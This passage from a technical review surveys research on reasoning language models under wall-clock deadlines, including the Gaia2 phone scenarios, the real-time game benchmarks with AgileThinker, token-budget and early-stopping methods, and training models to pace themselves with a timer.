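These figures would differ in other settings. The researchers tested models from only one provider, collected the answers in about an hour, and treat the results as descriptive. Hard cases made up a third of the test but only 2.5% of ordinary decisions. Weighted by how often each kind of decision normally occurs, the gains at 2.1 seconds were 0.037 for standard Opus, 0.163 for accelerated Opus and 0.224 for Sonnet, which leaves their order unchanged. The comparison used recorded answers to a prompt that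 allowed 60 seconds, but in a separate check, telling Haiku and Opus the real deadline changed their gains by at most about 0.02.

The tasks are also artificial. Every decision can be made correctly with a short calculation, so a real laboratory with a problem this simple wouldn't need a language model. Each case involves only one decision, so mistakes can't build up. The comparison is good evidence that buying speed can be worthwhile when many answers would otherwise be slightly late, but other users can't use it to predict how much they would gain.

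A system can partly make up for slow reasoning by requesting a direct and a thinking answer at the same time and using the direct one if the thinking answer is late. Barazandeh and colleagues applied this rule to the recorded Haiku answers from the five-deadline experiment. On average, it gained 0.008 more than the better of the two modes at each deadline, and it cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. In a live test at 2.1 and 4 seconds, the gain was 0.0125, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. Accelerated Opus with Sonnet's direct answer as the backup gained 0.313 in a replay at 2.1 seconds, the best result at that deadline of any single model or combination they evaluated on the 480 decisions.

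### Errands on a simulated phone

An assistant that carries out a longer task may have to meet several deadlines in a row. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, chat and taxi booking. The phone's clock keeps running while the model generates text. In one of the 160 time-sensitive scenarios, the assistant has to ask colleagues who is ordering the cab, wait three minutes, and order one itself if nobody replies.

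A timed action counts only if it happens between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after it is due. The assistant fails the scenario if any required action is missing or mistimed. It can make only one tool call per step, so it may need several model calls to react to an event. If it needs four calls in 25 seconds, each has an average of 6.25 seconds, enough for at most 375 tokens at 60 tokens per second.

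More reasoning made GPT-5 better at ordinary tasks and worse at these:

| GPT-5 effort | Tasks with many actions but no timing | Time-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

When Froger and colleagues removed the delay caused by generating text, GPT-5's score at high effort on the time-sensitive tasks rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 moved ahead, so the delay had hidden its better decisions.

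These gains are an upper limit on what faster generation could add, and the experiment doesn't show how much of those gains a twofold or tenfold speed-up would bring. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Some scenarios also require several actions at nearly the same time, and a program that makes one call after another can't always manage that, however fast the model decodes.

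### Games that don't wait

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, varied the time available in smaller steps. Their Real-Time Reasoning Gym has three games: crossing a busy road, steering a snake toward food, and cooking with a partner. Each game advances after the model generates a fixed number of tokens. If the model hasn't chosen a move by then, the game applies a default, which is to continue in the same direction or, in the cooking game, to stand still.

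They compared DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which plans several moves ahead. A third system, AgileThinker, combines the two. R1 keeps planning in the background, and toward the end of each step V3 reads the current state of the game and R1's unfinished reasoning, then picks a move. These are average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best result seen in each game:

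| Tokens per game step | V3, quick moves | R1, planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

If each game step lasts a fixed number of seconds, each row also represents a system half as fast as the one above. Doubling R1's speed from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens per step raises its score by 66 points on a 100-point scale, but doubling it from 4,000 to 8,000 adds only 6. When R1 is slow, it can do worse than having no plan, because it carries out moves that suited an earlier state of the game. For AgileThinker, which always has a reasonable move ready, going from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens adds only 11 points.

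AgileThinker's advantage doesn't seem to come only from running two models at once. In a further test, where the two models appear to have shared a token supply, it scored between 0.58 and 0.85 on the three games, still better than either model alone.

Cutting R1 off at 4,000 tokens and demanding a move did not work well. R1 averaged 0.01, because the forced stop usually produced no useful move. Budget forcing may therefore do much worse in games like these than on mathematics problems, at least with a model that hasn't been trained with such limits. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got much better results from a small model that they did train this way in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*.

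Wen and colleagues also ran the games in wall-clock time. DeepSeek's service generated about 21 tokens per second, so they made each step last six minutes, long enough to generate about 8,000 tokens. R1 scored at most 0.12 in any game, and AgileThinker scored between 0.45 and 0.89. Even at 1,647 tokens per second, the speed Artificial Analysis measured for gpt-oss-120b at Cerebras, generating 8,000 tokens would take about five seconds, which is far too long for each step of Snake at the pace people play it.

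## Can a model fit its reasoning to a clock?

A language model has no direct sense of elapsed time. Unless someone adds a clock to the prompt, nothing in its input or output tokens indicates whether the last thousand took 20 seconds or two minutes to generate. The model's speed also varies with the hardware and the load.

A model can't determine in advance how long a problem will take. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats each attempt under a token limit as having three possible outcomes, so estimating its length addresses only part of the problem. A faster machine doesn't help a model that stops before using the extra time, or one that is still reasoning at the deadline.

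Models also tend to keep writing after they have found the answer. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) gives an example in which a model reached the right answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), Datta, Zhao and colleagues found that models wrote an average of 760 more tokens after their answer had changed for the last time. At 50 tokens per second, those 760 tokens take about 15 seconds.

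### Keeping time from outside

The program that runs the model can watch the clock instead:

1. It measures the current decoding speed r.
2. It reserves A tokens for the final answer.
3. When t seconds of a T-second deadline have passed, it calculates the remaining thinking budget as r(T − t) − A.
4. It repeats the calculation as the speed changes, and forces an answer when the budget reaches zero.

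Suppose the deadline is 30 seconds, the first token arrives after 2 seconds, the model generates 50 tokens per second, and the answer needs 200 tokens. The remaining 28 seconds are enough for 1,400 tokens, which leaves 1,200 for thinking. Now suppose the speed drops to 25 tokens per second after 600 thinking tokens, when 14 seconds have passed.

| | Speed stays at 50 | Speed halves, limit stays at 1,200 | Speed halves, program updates the limit |
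|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | 1,200 | 1,200 | 800 |
| Thinking ends | 26 s | 38 s | 22 s |
| Answer complete | 30 s | 46 s | 30 s |

The answer is 16 seconds late if the token limit stays fixed. Updating the limit makes the answer arrive on time but reduces the thinking by a third.

Updating can't help if the slowdown comes after 22 seconds, because 200 tokens at the lower speed take 8 seconds. A cautious program would therefore always stop the model's thinking at 22 seconds. When the speed doesn't drop, the model loses 200 thinking tokens, or about a quarter of a doubling. If a doubling adds five points of accuracy, that lowers accuracy by about 1.3 points.

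The answer may also need far more tokens than expected. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, cut off open models partway through their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. After early cuts on harder problems, the models sometimes kept reasoning in their final answers, making them ten times as long as normal. In the example above, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 40 seconds, longer than the whole deadline. When the researchers also inserted the start of a formatted answer, the mathematics answers became shorter but less accurate. This had little effect on programming problems, because the models often continued reasoning in code comments.

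This kind of control requires access to the running model. Wu and colleagues could not run the same test on closed models, whose interfaces don't let users interrupt the reasoning and continue from there. Users also can't adjust a token limit or effort setting once generation has started, even if the service slows down.

A program can also adjust decoding speed to suit the deadline. *TimeBill* (Fan, Zou and Ma) predicts the length of a response and the time it will take, then discards more of the key-value cache when time is short. This speeds up decoding, but the model may lose information it needs.

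### Choosing the amount of computation in advance

Some systems estimate how much computation a question needs before the model starts. Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026), in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained small predictors to estimate each question's difficulty or the length of reasoning it needs, then used the estimates to divide a fixed number of tokens among a batch of questions. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy by up to 7.9 points compared with giving every question the same budget. The gain comes from moving tokens between questions, so it isn't available for a single question with its own deadline. The method also doesn't measure seconds.

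Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, include time explicitly. For each question, their system chooses among majority voting, beam search, and best-of-N, in which a second model picks the best of N answers. It also chooses settings such as the number of answers. It picks the option with the highest utility,

U = a − λ_T × tokens − λ_L × seconds,

where a is the predicted chance of a right answer, and the two λ values express how much the user minds spending tokens and waiting. If beam search would add 10 points of accuracy and 30 seconds, and tokens cost nothing, it is worth using only when a second of waiting costs less than a third of a point.

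The test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The system offered better trade-offs between accuracy and resource use than any fixed method. With no penalty on tokens, it reached nearly 50% accuracy at about 40 seconds per question. As the penalties rose, it used beam search less and generated fewer answers.

However, the system doesn't respond to the time that actually passes. Its time estimates are averages for each method, measured on one A100, so they would be wrong on a busy server. A penalty per second is also different from a deadline. With a 30-second limit, an answer after 31 seconds may be worthless, but the formula scores it only slightly lower than one after 29.

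### Stopping when the answer looks certain

Another approach is to check the model's progress as it reasons. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025) request a trial answer after every 1,000 thinking tokens. They define certainty as the lowest probability the model gives to any token of that answer. The model stops reasoning once certainty reaches a threshold such as 0.99. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.70, its certainty is 0.70, so the model continues.

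On AIME 2025, averaged over 64 runs, a threshold of 0.99 lowered the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter distilled model from 47.7% to 46.6%, and a threshold of 0.96 lowered it to 44.7%. The 0.99 threshold saved more than two million tokens in total, or just over 1,000 per answer. Nogueira and colleagues calculated these results by cutting short stored reasoning chains, so they didn't measure the time saved. Checking every 1,000 tokens is also too infrequent for short deadlines. In the 30-second example, the program would check only once.

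Certainty can also help a system decide whether to use an answer. In a test that subtracted a point for each wrong answer, Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 17.3 out of 30 when it could abstain and 14.3 when it answered everything. A system with a safe default action could take that action if certainty is still low at the deadline.

Results were less encouraging in a broader comparison, *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten stopping methods on five models and eight benchmarks and counted the tokens used to check whether to stop. No method was consistently best. DEER, which stops based on the probabilities in a short trial continuation, lowered gpt-oss-20b's average on mathematics and science from 82.4% to 77.3%, and Qwen3.5-4B's from 80.2% to 68.6%. A more cautious statistical method preserved both averages but saved few tokens.

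Short trial answers were especially uninformative for programming, where the first 20 tokens are often just imports and function declarations. Stopping later didn't always help. When one method had stopped gpt-oss-20b at a right answer on GPQA Diamond, later stops on the same chain gave a wrong answer 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.8% on AIME 2026. Some of these changes are random, but in tests at random stopping points, reversals were larger than Nguyen and colleagues expected from sampling noise alone.

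None of these stopping rules uses a clock. They can deliver an answer sooner, but with one question and a fixed deadline, they raise accuracy only if further thinking would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. They are more useful when the system can use the saved time on other questions.

### Asking the model to hurry

The simplest way to put a model under time pressure is to tell it to hurry. In another test, Wu and colleagues interrupted a model's chain of thought with a request to answer faster, then let it continue. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b generally wrote less, while Magistral, another open model, wrote about as much as before.

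Accuracy stayed about the same on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on AIME and programming problems. Much of this loss came from what the researchers call panic, in which a model stops reasoning after using less than 1% of its remaining token allowance and gives a wrong answer. Prompting Qwen3-8B to reason in very short notes raised the panic rate on AIME from 3.8% to 13.1%.

These models did not adapt their reasoning to a time limit in seconds. The request didn't tell them how much time was left, so they couldn't judge how much to shorten their reasoning. Even an exact deadline may not change much, since it had little effect on the value of the answers in the laboratory test by Barazandeh and colleagues.

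### Training a model with a clock

*Interoception*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Singh, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to pace itself. The task was Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Qwen3-4B had budgets of 1 to 40 seconds and wrote in chunks of up to 128 tokens. After each chunk, a message gave the elapsed and remaining time. The clock was simulated and advanced about 4.5 seconds per full chunk.

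Singh measured pacing by the correlation between how long the model took to answer and its time budget. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model consistently takes longer when it has more time, and a correlation of 0 would mean that its answer time is unrelated to the budget. The time score in the table is 1 for an answer within the budget. For a late answer, the score falls in proportion to the delay, so an answer that takes twice the budget scores 0.5.

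| Reward during training | Right answers | Correlation with budget | Problems answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Correctness only | 55% | −0.01 | 58% |
| Correctness × time score | 41% | 0.16 | 78% |
| Correctness + 0.15 × time score | 50% | −0.06 | 58% |
| Correctness + 0.30 × time score | 17% | 0.90 | 100% |

The untrained model already adjusted its pace to the reported seconds. Training either made it more accurate but removed this pacing, or preserved the pacing but barely improved accuracy. On one problem with a budget of 9.9 seconds, the untrained model answered after 14.3 seconds and the model trained only for correctness after 39.5. When Singh trained a well-paced model further for correctness while penalizing changes in its behavior, the pacing disappeared at every penalty strength.

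The accuracy figures include late answers, so they don't show which model would do best under a hard deadline. Most settings had only one training run. Because the simulated clock ran at a nearly constant speed, the experiment can't show whether the untrained model would adjust if its decoding suddenly slowed down.

*Timely Machine* reports more success with a different reward. A late answer earns nothing, even if it is right, whereas all of Singh's rewards in the table still gave some credit for late right answers. A right answer on time earns a bonus that grows as the model uses more of the available time. The model can call a timer while it reasons. During training, the researchers rescaled the generation time reported to the model to imitate faster and slower machines, so counting tokens would not have been a reliable substitute for checking the timer.

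They started from Qwen3-8B, trained it on examples that used the timer, and then applied reinforcement learning. This table shows the share of answers that arrived on time when the limit was three quarters of the time each model normally took:

| Training | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Timer examples | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Timer examples, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
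| Timer examples, then reinforcement learning with the time reward | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning undid much of it on AIME and all of it on MATH, which fits Singh's finding that rewarding only correctness worsens pacing. The fully trained model was also more accurate than Qwen3-8B under this limit, scoring 33.3% to Qwen3-8B's 26.7% on AIME (a difference of only two problems) and 52% to its 42% on MATH.

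This model adapted to the time limit to some extent. It used the timer on every question, and its reasoning got longer as the limit increased, while the ordinary Qwen models' reasoning hardly lengthened. In one example with a limit of 5.31 seconds, it checked the timer at 0.54 and 1.36 seconds, then answered correctly. But almost half of its answers on AIME and GPQA Diamond were still late. The tests also varied the time limit rather than the decoding speed, so they don't measure how well it adapts to a sudden slowdown in decoding.

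*RUBATO* (Shih, Peng and colleagues, 2026) handles varying decoding speed in a model that listens, speaks and thinks at the same time. Audio arrives in frames of 80 milliseconds, and the number of thinking tokens that fit between two frames depends on the hardware. If the model numbers all tokens in one sequence, a faster machine fits more thinking tokens between the audio frames, so the frames' position numbers are further apart. *RUBATO* numbers the real-time and thinking tokens separately, which keeps the spacing of the audio the same.

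The researchers trained RUBATO at only two speeds, one thinking token per frame and unlimited thinking within a frame. On spoken GSM8K questions, the best version scored between 48.7% and 51.1% at all the speeds they tested, while a version with a single sequence fell to as low as 1.7%. Faster decoding cut the time to the answer by a factor of up to 6.5, and the model filled the wait with speech. RUBATO therefore stays about equally accurate when the speed changes, but it doesn't fit its reasoning to a deadline. On faster hardware, it answers sooner and doesn't use the saved time to think longer.
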